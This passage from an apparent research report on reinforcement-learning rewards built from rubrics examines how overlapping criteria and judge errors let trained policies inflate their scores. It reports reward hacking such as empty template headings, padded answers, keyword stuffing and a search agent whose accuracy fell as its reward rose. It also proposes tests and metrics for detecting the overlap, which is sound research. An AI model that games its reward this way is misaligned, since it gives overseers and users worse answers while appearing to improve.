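Diverging curves therefore mean that at least one judge's error rates changed as the answers changed. The training judge is the obvious candidate, because a policy that learns to fool it will raise a. But the graph would look the same if the gold judge became harsher. For example, if the gold judge unfairly takes 20 points off any answer with template headings, and the share of such answers grows from 10% to 60%, its average score drops by 10 points even when the content is as good as before.

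Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their curves alone cannot exclude this. They argue against it by pointing to the answers, since a list of placeholders is a poor answer by any standard, and to the criteria that the training judge overclaimed. In science, some of the fall may also reflect answers that hit the length limit before reaching required content, though this is a smaller problem. They trained each configuration only once, with one exception, so nobody knows how much the curves would vary between runs.

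The training rubrics contained overlapping criteria. One prompt is a question about the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. Of the 16 criteria in its rubric, four concern the anatomical reason for the age pattern, which is outside the question, and one of those four requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Three more concern the age after which the injury becomes rare. Only two require a brief answer focused on the age range. Another criterion requires each of two synonyms for the condition to appear at least twice, so it directly rewards repetition.

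These results don't show that overlap caused the decline, because the comparison runs never varied the amount of overlap. The wide gap between the two judges makes wrong verdicts the likelier explanation, although redundancy may have increased the reward from each one. Yang and colleagues got better gold scores by dropping similar criteria together than by dropping criteria at random, but comparing two remedies gives weaker evidence about the effect of overlap than comparing two levels of it would.

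### Rubrics that mostly ask for more

A stronger training judge removes much of the problem of wrongly accepted criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and checked it every 25 steps. They measured how many of the criteria newly accepted by the training judge were rejected by all three models on a panel of stronger judges. On medical prompts, that share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

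Even so, when the same frontier judges could not see the rubric, they preferred the original model to the one trained on GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts on 78.4% of prompts. When they could see it, they preferred the trained model on 85.8%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show which aspects of quality declined.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
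| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list containing several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it decides part of the trade-off in question in advance, so the judges were not entirely neutral. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24.

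Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that guard against false statements, fabricated details and the like carried 8.6%. Over training, satisfaction of the first kind rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

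Those weights gave the policy little incentive to be careful. The gain on presence criteria added about 13.4 points of reward (14.9 × 0.902). If the trained model had also failed every criterion of the other kind, it would have lost about 4.4 points (51.6 × 0.086), and its total reward would still have risen.

Average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt's answers at eight points in training with that prompt's own average, so that differences in difficulty between prompts would not distort the result. Satisfaction of presence criteria correlated with length at 0.53, while the correlation for the other criteria was close to zero. Answers that satisfied more presence criteria also contained more incorrect claims, with a correlation of 0.20, but not a higher proportion of them. The simplest reading is that longer answers made more claims,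 both true and false. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they never trained on a rubric with a different balance of criteria.

They also did not measure overlap between criteria. Presence criteria can make up 90% of a rubric's weight and all require different things, yet a policy trained on that rubric could still become long-winded. Their results fit the common-cause case described earlier, in which different requirements reward one habit. But a correlation of 0.53 means that a linear relation with length accounts for only about 28% of the variation in presence scores, so these criteria are far from interchangeable with a criterion that rewards length.

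Mahmoud and colleagues' catalogue of judging errors suggests one way distinct criteria could become redundant in practice. They classified 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion that the whole panel rejected. In 21% of them, the judge had checked only whether the answer was on the right topic. If three criteria require the dose, the timing and the risks of a drug, and a judge accepts all three because the answer discusses the drug, they act as a single requirement in training. Nobody has measured how often that happens, and checking the wording of the criteria alone would not reveal it.

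### A search agent with a five-part reward

Redundancy is easier to look for in a reward with only a few components. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

- correctness, measured by how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference answer;
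- grounding, measured by how far they overlap with the passages that the agent retrieved;
- a penalty for each search or extra turn;
- a penalty for repeating similar searches;
- a penalty for malformed search commands.

At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions, averaged over several datasets. By step 1,000, that had fallen to 19.9%, although the grounding score was about 88% and the training score was about 0.50. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, and answers grew until the length limit cut them off. After Verma doubled the limit, the run collapsed again at step 1,416. The book's text dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, when the breakdown became more visible, but its table shows that accuracy fell before step 1,000.

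The size of the early drop is uncertain. The project first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset, and Verma calculates that a score near 50% on a set that small has a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 points. In a later run with an ungated sum, the agent's performance declined but did not collapse.

Verma's explanation is that each behavioural term gave points whether or not the answer was right, and that these points were easier to earn than points for correctness. The grounding term fits this explanation well, because an agent can score highly on grounding by copying words from a retrieved passage, even if it doesn't find the answer there and gets the question wrong.

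But the definitions also suggest that the three penalties overlap. An agent that searches only once receives the smallest penalty for searching, cannot repeat itself and has only one chance to write a malformed command. Making fewer searches therefore reduces all three penalties, just as writing more satisfies all three thoroughness criteria in the running example. By step 1,000 the agent was making about one search per question. This is consistent with the three penalties having combined to discourage searching, though a single large penalty on the number of searches would have the same effect.

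Removing one penalty at a time would help separate the explanations. If the three overlap heavily, removing the penalty for repeated searches should change little, because the other two would still discourage extra searches. Verma planned such tests, but the run without grounding ran out of memory near step 618, the run without the search penalty stopped near step 250, and the run without the repetition penalty had not started. The book also warns that closely correlated components are "one direction wearing five hats", but it says this about keeping training stable, not about this failure.

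The behavioural terms also did some good. When Verma trained on correctness alone, the agent flooded the search tool with queries and then collapsed. Deleting every term that overlaps with another could bring that behaviour back.

### Same criteria, different reward

None of the studies so far isolates the cause of the decline, because each changes too little or too much at once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that training never rewarded, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.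 When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The researchers then tested other explanations. Shortening the answers by 42% left appropriateness about the same, so length alone did not explain the loss in appropriateness. Keeping the criteria's wording but giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss. This is good evidence that simply summing the criteria was part of the problem, but it does not show that double counting was. In their scheme, a group keeps the combined weight of its members, so three exact copies in one group would still pass or fail together and carry three weights. Grouping therefore does not correct double counting, and the gain most plausibly came from ending the credit for easy criteria in a group that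 the answer otherwise fails.

In one test, which required no training, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. For comparison, paraphrasing changed it by about one point. One mention might raise the reward that much by satisfying several overlapping criteria or a single criterion with a large weight. We can't tell which from the total reward, but we could from the verdicts on individual criteria.

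Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also come close to testing redundant criteria in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, and varied which components the reward contained. A much larger model then classified the trained models' responses. When a 2-billion-parameter model was trained with a reward based only on the structure of the output, the larger model labelled 42.6% of its responses as reward hacking. Adding a component that looked for keywords from the reference answer reduced this to 25.5%. Adding another that used keywords to check for visual evidence raised it slightly, to 27.7%. On ambiguous images the rise was larger, from 30.6% to 36.7%.

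An extra criterion can therefore make a reward worse. Both added components relied on keywords, and a response stuffed with plausible nouns might satisfy either. Yao and colleagues, however, attribute the harm to an unreliable check, and replacing the keywords with a model that judged the visual evidence reduced hacking on a separate chart task. The added components brought new information along with any overlap, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a criterion were simply repeated.

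### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only the number of copies of a criterion. A comparable test may exist in robotics or control, which have used hand-built sums of reward terms for much longer. Testing exact copies in a simulator would add little to what Pan and colleagues found by setting the weights wrong directly. The open question is what happens under partial overlap, where each version of a criterion is judged separately and the policy can satisfy one without the others.

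A direct test could use the three properties from the running example and vary only the thoroughness part. Correctness and concision would each have one criterion, with a weight of 1, in every condition.

| Condition | Thoroughness part of the rubric | Total weight on thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| A | One criterion with weight 1 | 1 |
| B | One criterion with weight 3 | 3 |
| C | Three differently worded criteria, weight 1 each | 3 |
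| D | Three differently worded criteria, weight 1/3 each | 1 |
| E | As A, plus two criteria that every response satisfies | 1 |

Comparing A with B shows the harm from too much weight. Comparing B with C shows whether overlapping criteria have any effect beyond adding weight, for instance by giving the judge more chances to make a mistake or by averaging out its mistakes. Condition D uses several wordings but keeps their combined weight at the intended level, so it tests whether merging a block's weight is enough to make the repetition harmless. Condition E controls for list length. Its two extra criteria have no direct effect on a GRPO update, but a judge that reads a longer list in one call may score the other criteria less accurately.

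All runs would need the same prompts, starting model, training judge and number of steps. At regular points in training, a gold judge would score the three properties separately on new prompts, with equal weights. If over-counting works as the effort model predicts, B and C should end with more thoroughness and less correctness or concision than A. This difference should appear even among answers on which both judges agree. A further check would be to repeat the experiment with extra copies of the concision criterion. Over-counting should then make answers shorter, whereas a general weakness of long rubrics would give no reason to expect this.

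Single runs would not be enough. Verma gives the standard formula for the number of runs needed in each condition:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

Δ is the difference to detect, and σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed. The two constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If σ is 5 points, Verma's figure for his own setup, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 4 runs per condition, and detecting one of 5 points takes about 16. Each of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues used 16 high-end graphics processors for about a day and a half. On the same hardware, five conditions with 4 runs each would take a month. With 16 runs each, they would take four months.

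A cheaper version could do without a language-model judge. Li and colleagues' arithmetic task already uses a program to score correctness and response length, so every score is accurate. One group of models could train with a single bonus for staying under 200 tokens, a second with three bonuses of the same size for staying under 200, 220 and 240 tokens, and a third with the single bonus at triple weight. Any loss of correctness in the second and third groups, compared with the first, would come from over-counting brevity rather than from judge error.

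## Finding overlap in a list of criteria before training

Before training, a designer can look for overlap by reading the criteria and by comparing a judge's verdicts on a sample of responses. Reading the criteria is quick, but it misses those that are worded differently and reward the same behaviour. Comparing verdicts reveals some of these, but it requires scoring many responses.

### Where overlap comes from

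Automatic rubric writing is the most obvious source of overlap. Yang and colleagues print a full 16-criterion rubric for a question about the probability that a roll of a standard die is neither a multiple of 5 nor odd. The answer is 1/2. A text-similarity procedure sorted 12 of the criteria into five blocks and left four on their own. The three criteria in one block cover simplifying the fraction, using the formula for a probability and stating the answer. Two of the four leftover criteria require the right count of outcomes (three out of six) and a calculation written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A response containing the single LaTeX line P = 3/6 = 1/2 would probably pass all five. A question this simple has few separate things to get right, so a long rubric will mostly split and rephrase them.

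Methods that aim for complete coverage can make this worse. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics from four generators and had two language models rate them (higher is better). Query-Only writes a rubric from the question alone, and Response-Aware also uses sample responses. Q-World keeps expanding its list with finer detail and new scenarios and perspectives. ARTS-Hybrid, Qian and colleagues' own method, penalises overlap as it builds the rubric.

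| Generator | Coverage (DeepSeek) | Non-redundancy (DeepSeek) | Coverage (Llama) | Non-redundancy (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Only | 1.93 | 2.35 | 3.68 | 3.42 |
| Response-Aware | 1.97 | 2.33 | 3.71 | 3.25 |
| Q-World | 2.08 | 1.04 | 4.48 | 1.95 |
| ARTS-Hybrid | 2.16 | 2.85 | 4.01 | 4.07 |

The Llama model rated Q-World's rubrics highest for coverage and lowest for non-redundancy. Both models ranked the four generators in the same order on non-redundancy, but their ratings of the same rubrics differed by about a point. Designers can therefore use such ratings to compare generators, but not to decide whether a particular rubric is acceptable.

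Overlap can also arise between the parts of a reward when each part is clean. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine three scores, each between 0 and 1: a rubric score s_r, an overall quality score s_g from a language model, and the pass rate s_c of small programs that check explicit constraints such as length limits. The reward is

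R = (s_r + s_c + α s_g) / (2 + α)

and prompts without explicit constraints drop s_c and divide by 1 + α. The rubric is supposed to have little internal overlap. But the overall score presumably rewards correctness and thoroughness a second time, and the same model supplies both that score and the rubric verdicts. Suppose a prompt has no explicit constraints, α is 1, and the rubric gives thoroughness, correctness and concision a third each. If the overall score happens to depend 60% on thoroughness and 20% on each of the others, the implied weight of thoroughness is (0.33 + 0.60)/2, or about 47%.

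Weng and colleagues want the overall score because judging criteria one at a time can miss how they interact, and the four models they trained improved on all five benchmarks. So this overlap may well be worth having, but nobody can read the implied weights off the formula. The constraint programs come from the prompt rather than the rubric, so a program and a rubric criterion could also both score the same length limit. When a prompt has only one such constraint and α is 1, the program alone determines a third of the reward.

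The judge can confuse criteria that are distinct on paper. Qian and colleagues took responses that met every criterion in an expert-written rubric, edited each one so that exactly one criterion failed, and had a judge check every criterion separately. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported only the one failure in 26.8% of cases, and Llama 3.1 405B in 33.9%. Rates this low are possible even when individual verdicts are fairly accurate, since a judge that is right 88% of the time on each of ten criteria would get all ten right only 28% of the time. The errors also need not come from a general impression of the response. Still, with errors this common, two criteria that differ on paper may differ much less in the reward. The risk is probably greater when the judge gives all its verdicts in one call, as in Yang and colleagues' runs, because its verdict on one criterion can influence the next.

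Hand-written rewards can also overlap, as the three penalties in Verma's search agent seem to have done, and so can scores from learned models. If one model rates helpfulness, another rates depth, and both give long answers higher scores, adding their scores rewards length twice.

### Reading the wording

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) developed a taxonomy of nine rubric faults from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. One of the faults is redundancy, and they suggest two questions that people can use to check for it by hand. Do the separate criteria provide different information about the response? Would removing one change anything besides the allocation of points? For a rubric that gives 5 points each for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand, the answer to both is no.

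They do not count criteria as redundant merely because one depends on the other. Code must compile to pass its tests, but compiling and passing are different achievements, and a rubric can sensibly reward both. They do count a criterion as redundant when another fully subsumes it, and it isn't always obvious which case a nested pair falls under. When setting the weights, whether the pair is called redundant matters less than the penalty it creates. Code that doesn't compile loses both sets of points, and the designer has to decide whether that is intended.

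Reading every pair is slow. A rubric with 30 criteria has 435 pairs, and a dataset can have tens of thousands of rubrics. Yang and colleagues automate the comparison in five steps:

1. Convert each criterion into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
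3. Link every pair with a similarity of at least 0.62.
4. Treat each connected group of criteria as a block.
5. If a block contains more than three criteria and more than about 40% of the rubric, break it up into single criteria.

The last step breaks up large blocks completely to guard against chains. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one block, however little A resembles C. If both similarities are 0.62, the similarity between A and C can be as low as 2 × 0.62² − 1 = −0.23. But this step can also discard real overlap. In a 30-criterion rubric, the limit is 12 criteria per block, so a group of 13 near-duplicates would be treated as having no overlap.

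The threshold is a judgement call as well. Yang and colleagues found that blocks formed at 0.60 often joined criteria that shared a broad topic but had different requirements. They chose 0.62 without testing how other values affect training. If such a small change matters, anyone using a different embedding model or dataset should inspect some blocks before using 0.62.

In the two rubrics that Yang and colleagues print in full, the procedure groups some distinct criteria and separates some that overlap. In the die rubric, one block combines listing the six possible outcomes with using correct terminology, though a response could easily do one without the other. Yang and colleagues describe the criteria in a block as restating one requirement in different words, which seems too strong here. In the rubric on nursemaid's elbow, one criterion requires the response to say that the injury peaks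 between ages 2 and 3, and another requires it to give that range as an exact interval in its own sentence. Any response that meets the second also meets the first, yet the procedure put them in different blocks.

A language model can compare the criteria directly. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a system that predicts which of two pieces of code people will prefer. When the two pieces tie on a criterion, the system splits that criterion into at most two narrower ones, and a model then checks whether the new criteria are redundant with the existing list. It makes sense to check at that point because splitting is likely to create overlap.

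A designer who uses this approach should ask the model about each pair in both directions, for example whether criterion A covers at least 70% of what criterion B requires, and whether B covers at least 70% of what A requires. Two yeses suggest that the criteria are duplicates, and one yes suggests that one is nested in the other. The percentage indicates roughly how strict the model should be, but overlap in meaning can't be calculated exactly, so people should check a sample of the answers.

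### A test with planted duplicates

One can test whether a measure detects redundancy by adding redundant criteria on purpose. Aich and colleagues took 60 expert-written rubrics, 30 for professional work tasks and 30 for command-line tasks, and had a language model paraphrase half of the criteria in each. They told the model to keep the same boundary between passing and failing but to hide the duplication from a casual reader. This added an average of 7.3 criteria per rubric. They gave each copy the same weight as its original, then rescaled all the weights to the old total, so a duplicated requirement counted twice as much as before relative to the unduplicated ones.

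Aich and colleagues' redundancy score is the average cosine similarity of all pairs of criteria whose similarity is at least 0.8, or zero if there are no such pairs. The score rose by an average of 0.64 standard deviations when they planted duplicate criteria. It did not change significantly when they planted any of seven other faults, such as deleted criteria or vague wording, in separate copies of the same rubrics. A rise in this score is therefore fairly specific evidence of redundancy.

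The score doesn't show how much redundancy there is. On 15 of the rubrics, Aich and colleagues duplicated a quarter, a half and three quarters of the criteria, and the score stayed flat. This happened because the formula gives a score of 0.9 whether there is one pair with a similarity of 0.9 or twenty. A designer who wants to know how serious the problem is should count the similar pairs or add up their weights.

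Other measures of rubric quality did little to reveal the overlap. A panel of simulated experts rated the criteria about as essential as before, and their average relevance to the task's objectives rose slightly. That makes sense, because a copy of a relevant criterion is also relevant. Checks that rate criteria one at a time can't detect repetition and may even give a repetitive list a higher score.

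Asking a strong model what is wrong with a rubric also has limits. Claude Opus 4.8 was given the clean and damaged rubrics and had to name the planted fault or answer that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time, but it recognised only 18% of the clean rubrics as clean. A simple classifier using 17 numerical measures named the planted fault in 75% of the damaged rubrics, but its inputs were the changes from each rubric's undamaged version, which no designer has.

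The planted criteria were logically equivalent to the originals, so this test was easier than finding overlap in most real rubrics. It provides little evidence about detecting criteria that overlap by half, or differently worded criteria that both reward length.

### Comparing verdicts

Verdicts show whether two criteria behave alike, whatever their wording. The procedure is to sample several responses to one prompt from the model that is about to be trained, have the training judge score them on every criterion, and compute the correlation of each pair of verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts, this correlation is called φ. Let a be the number of responses that pass both criteria, b and c the numbers that pass only the first or only the second, and d the number that fail both. Then

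φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

It is 1 when the verdicts always match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are always opposite.

Suppose a judge scores 16 responses for coverage and detail in the running example. Six pass both, two pass only coverage, one passes only detail and seven fail both. Then φ = (42 − 2)/√(8 × 8 × 7 × 9) = 0.63, so the two criteria overlap substantially. The simple rate of agreement is less informative because it is high whenever nearly every response passes both criteria, even if the few failures don't coincide. For example, if 14 responses pass both criteria and the other two each fail a different one, the verdicts match on 88% of responses, but φ is −0.07.

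When a criterion has the same verdict on every response, the formula divides by zero and φ is undefined. Yang and colleagues leave such criteria out, since they have no effect on that GRPO update. But an undefined φ doesn't show that two criteria are independent. If every response passes two exact duplicates, their φ is undefined, but it becomes 1 as soon as one response fails them. Before that happens, the duplication can be found only by comparing the wording of the criteria.

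A correlation threshold can also miss nested criteria. Suppose one criterion requires a response to apply the bicarbonate formula, and a stricter one requires it to show the steps as well. If 12 of 16 responses meet the first and 4 of those 12 also meet the second, φ is only 0.33, even though every response that meets the stricter criterion meets the looser one. Yang and colleagues grouped verdicts at φ ≥ 0.6 in one analysis, and that threshold would miss this pair. A better check for nesting is whether any response passes the stricter criterion but fails the looser one, since none will if the criteria are nested.

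Weak correlations can also add up. If 20 criteria each have a correlation of 0.14 with response length and nothing else in common, any two of them have a correlation of about 0.02, which no threshold would flag. But their total has a correlation of 0.53 with length, the same as Mahmoud and colleagues reported for criteria that reward the presence of something. The total reward is therefore worth correlating with simple features such as length, the number of headings and the number of claims.

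Yang and colleagues also measured this diffuse overlap by removing about half the criteria at random and calculating how much of the reward's variation was lost. They used 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the reduced reward and the full one. If the criteria were uncorrelated and varied equally, the loss would be about half. On eight science prompts with 16 responses each, it was 20%, so the remaining criteria still carried most of the same information.

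Near-duplicates are not necessary for a result like that. If K criteria vary equally and every pair has correlation r, keeping half of them gives

ρ² = ½ × [1 + (K − 1)r] / [1 + (K/2 − 1)r]

With eight criteria, a correlation of about 0.27 is enough to reduce the loss to 20%. The responses also came from late in training, so the same rubrics might have shown less overlap on the starting model's answers.

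### How much of the reward a block controls

After identifying a block, the designer then measures its influence. The wording of the criteria doesn't help with this. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential criteria to minor ones without changing the text, 16 of their 17 measures stayed the same.

A block's variance share measures its influence on a sample of responses. With weights that add up to 1, the share of block B is

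Σ_{k in B} w_k Cov(s_k, R) / Var(R)

The covariance is positive when responses that pass criterion k tend to have high total rewards. The shares of the criteria add up to 1 because R is the weighted sum of the scores.

The table applies this formula to the running example, assuming every criterion has the same variance. In the third column, none of the criteria are correlated. In the fourth, the three thoroughness criteria have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The last column also makes concision conflict with thoroughness, giving it a correlation of −0.5 with each thoroughness criterion.

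| Property | Nominal weight | Share, no correlation | Share, correlated copies | Share, copies and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 60% | 60% | 80% | 93% |
| Correctness | 20% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Concision | 20% | 20% | 10% | −7% |

The 80% figure assumes that each score has a variance of 1 and leaves out the equal weights, which cancel. Each thoroughness criterion has a covariance with the total of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so the block of three contributes 7.8. Correctness and concision contribute 1 each, which brings the total to 9.8, and 7.8/9.8 is about 80%. The block's influence exceeds its nominal weight of 60% because its scores rise and fall together.

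Variance shares also describe the start of training. As 1/λ rises from zero, where λ is the strength of the drift penalty described earlier, the reward gradually gains influence. The average score on criterion k begins to change at the rate Cov(s_k, R), and the average reward at the rate Var(R). A block's variance share is therefore the fraction of the initial gain in reward that comes from that block. Concision has a positive weight, but its share in the last column of the table is negative, so training will start by making responses less concise. A neural network can't adjust the probability of each response separately, so real updates will follow this calculation only roughly.

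The share depends on the sample as well as the weights. A yes-or-no score with pass rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.05 at 95%. If the three thoroughness criteria each pass 95% of the time, while correctness and concision each pass half the time and are uncorrelated with the rest, the block's share falls from 80% to 43%. A small share may just mean that the current model nearly always passes the criteria in the block.

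Aich and colleagues use another measure of influence, which can be calculated without any responses. It is the largest fraction of the total score that a response can keep after failing one essential criterion and passing all the others. In the running example, a wrong answer keeps 80%, and with a single thoroughness criterion it would keep 67%. Across their 60 expert-written rubrics, the average was 95%, so in long lists, failing even an essential criterion can lower the score very little. The calculation is unrealistic for redundant criteria, though, because a response hardly ever fails one copy and passes the rest. Treating each block as a single criterion corrects this.

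### Counting distinct criteria

It can help to summarise a whole rubric in one number. The *effective number of criteria* is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of criteria. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation lies along one independent direction. With K uncorrelated criteria, they all equal 1 and the effective number is K. If all K criteria always agree, one eigenvalue is K, the rest are zero and the effective number is 1.

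The effective number can be calculated from the correlations without computing the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues always sum to K, and their squares sum to the same total as all the squared correlations, including the 1s on the diagonal, so the effective number is K² divided by that total. For the running example with correlated copies, the total is 5 + 6 × 0.8² = 8.84, so the effective number of the five criteria is 25/8.84 = 2.8.

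If the three thoroughness criteria always agreed, the rubric would measure three properties, but its effective number would be 25/11, or about 2.3. The formula gives a lower figure when one direction dominates, which makes it useful for detecting over-counting but misleading as a count of properties. It also ignores the criteria's weights, which can be included by multiplying each score by its weight and using covariances instead of correlations.

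### How many responses are enough

GRPO's usual group of 16 responses is far too few to find overlap in a 30-criterion rubric. It gives only 480 verdicts for estimating 435 correlations, and 16 responses can vary in at most 15 independent directions once the average is subtracted.

With few responses, chance correlations look like overlap. The squared correlation between two unrelated criteria in a sample of n responses averages 1/(n − 1). For 30 unrelated criteria and 16 responses, the squared entries of the correlation matrix sum to about 30 + 870/15 = 88, so the effective number of criteria is about 30²/88, or 10. A designer would wrongly conclude that two thirds of the rubric was redundant. With 200 responses, the effective number would be about 26.

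Individual pairs are somewhat safer. If two unrelated criteria each pass in exactly 8 of 16 responses, the probability that φ reaches 0.6 is about 0.5%. Across 435 such pairs, we would still expect about two false links, and each can join two larger blocks.

Qian and colleagues measure overlap on only six responses per prompt, with two judges scoring each response on every criterion. In one analysis, they count two criteria as redundant if their scores have a correlation above 0.90. Their full method ranks the responses on each criterion and penalises a set of criteria by the highest rank correlation between any two of them. With six responses, two unrelated rankings have a 2.9% chance of a correlation of at least 0.83. Five unrelated criteria form ten pairs, so the chance that at least one pair has a correlation this high is roughly one in four. Six responses may be enough to choose between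 candidate rubrics when overlap is a minor factor in the choice, but not to decide that a particular criterion is a duplicate.

The remedy depends on the type of rubric. If the same criteria apply to every prompt, as in the running example, the designer can combine verdicts from hundreds of prompts after subtracting each prompt's average. Without this subtraction, all the criteria will look correlated because most responses pass everything on easy prompts and most fail on hard ones, even though GRPO never compares responses to different prompts. If every prompt has its own rubric, the designer can't combine verdicts and can get reliable correlations only by sampling many more responses to the same prompt. Doing this for a few dozen prompts would at least show whether the rubric-writing model tends to write redundant criteria.

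### What correlations leave open

When sample responses are chosen to vary in quality, it is harder to tell whether two criteria are redundant or both just track general quality. Qian and colleagues used two strong, two medium and two weak responses, from three different models. If two criteria both rank strong above medium above weak, but disagree about which response is better within every level, their rank correlation is still 0.83. Correctness and clarity could easily look redundant on this sample. Responses from the single model about to be trained are a better guide because they vary less in general ability, though some will still be better than others in every respect.

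Editing a response that passes both criteria, to see whether it can fail one and still pass the other, gives more direct evidence of overlap than collecting more responses. In the running example, cutting each point down to a few words removes the detail but keeps the coverage, so those two criteria are separable even if they usually agree. It is much harder to write a response that covers every relevant aspect but leaves out something the reader needs, so that pair is close to a duplicate.

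Such edits are practical on a large scale. Qian and colleagues made them for rubrics from two expert-written datasets and kept an edit only if the intended criterion changed and the others didn't. They succeeded on 1,498 of 1,500 rubrics, so nearly every rubric had at least one criterion that could fail alone, though this doesn't show that every criterion could.

A second judge helps separate overlap in the criteria from overlap caused by the judging. One judge scores coverage and another scores detail on the same responses. If the two criteria correlate as strongly as when a single judge scores both, the correlation probably comes from the responses themselves. If the correlation drops sharply, the single judge's general impression of each response may have raised it, although a noisy second judge would also lower it. Comparing the two judges' scores on the same criterion shows how noisy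 they are.

None of these checks can rule out overlap that training creates. Suppose a rubric has one criterion for mentioning side effects and another for mentioning alternatives, and the starting model meets each in 10% of its responses, independently, so φ is zero. The policy then learns to end some responses with a stock paragraph that mentions both. Once 40% of responses contain this paragraph, φ is 0.78. When all of them contain it, φ is undefined because neither verdict varies. A designer who measured φ only at the start and end of training would miss the overlap.

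Designers can anticipate some of these shortcuts by deliberately writing bad responses, such as headings with nothing under them, a list of keywords, or the same point made three times. If the training judge marks several criteria as met for a page of empty headings, those criteria form a block for that trick, however different their wording. This test covers only the tricks that someone thinks of, so φ and the variance shares are also worth recomputing every few dozen training steps from the judge's existing verdicts.

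## Merging, removing and reweighting overlapping criteria

A designer with a group of redundant criteria can delete all but one, merge them into a single criterion, split one weight among them, or set their weights with a formula based on the correlations between their verdicts. Each option has a different drawback, and the formulas often remove only part of the over-counting.

### Deleting, merging or splitting

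Deleting a criterion works well when it exactly duplicates another. In the running example, thoroughness, correctness and concision each get a third of the reward if the designer removes the criteria on detail and omissions. But the deleted criteria may have measured something that the remaining coverage criterion doesn't. A policy can then earn full marks for thoroughness by naming each relevant aspect in a few words.

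Nested criteria need more care, because deleting either one loses information. In the bicarbonate rubric, applying the formula earns 5 points and showing the steps earns 3 more. If a doctor thinks the calculation is worth 5 points with the steps and 3 without them, the formula criterion should be worth 3 points and the steps criterion 2. In longer chains of dependent criteria, each criterion should likewise get only the value it adds to the ones it depends on.

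Merging replaces the overlapping criteria with a single criterion that covers them all, such as "covers every relevant aspect in enough detail and leaves out nothing the reader needs". This corrects the excess weight, but a response that meets only two of the three requirements earns no credit for them. If every response in a GRPO group fails some part of the merged criterion, thoroughness has no effect on that update.

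Splitting keeps all three criteria and gives each a third of the weight intended for thoroughness. Partial success still earns partial credit, and the judge's errors average out to the extent that they differ between criteria. A trick that fools the judge on all three criteria still earns a third of the maximum reward, down from three fifths.

Both merging and splitting require a decision about how much the whole block should weigh. In the running example, the designer has already chosen one third. An automatically written rubric has only weights for individual criteria, so someone has to pick a rule for weighting the block. One possible rule is to give each block the largest weight among its criteria. The three calculation criteria in the bicarbonate rubric weigh 5, 3 and 3, so the block would get 5 points, divided among them in the same proportions. The rubric's total would fall from 22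 to 16.

| Response | Points out of 22 | Points out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A: does everything | 22 | 16.0 |
| B: calculates and doses, no explanation | 16 | 10.0 |
| C: doses and explains, no working | 14 | 11.3 |
| D: calculates, no dose | 8 | 3.6 |
| Group mean | 15 | 10.2 |

B scored above the group mean and C below it under the old weights. The new weights reverse this, so GRPO would now reinforce C, which explains the dose, over B, which shows the arithmetic. A doctor could defend either ranking, so the rule for setting block weights deserves as much scrutiny as the procedure for finding blocks.

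### The case against merging

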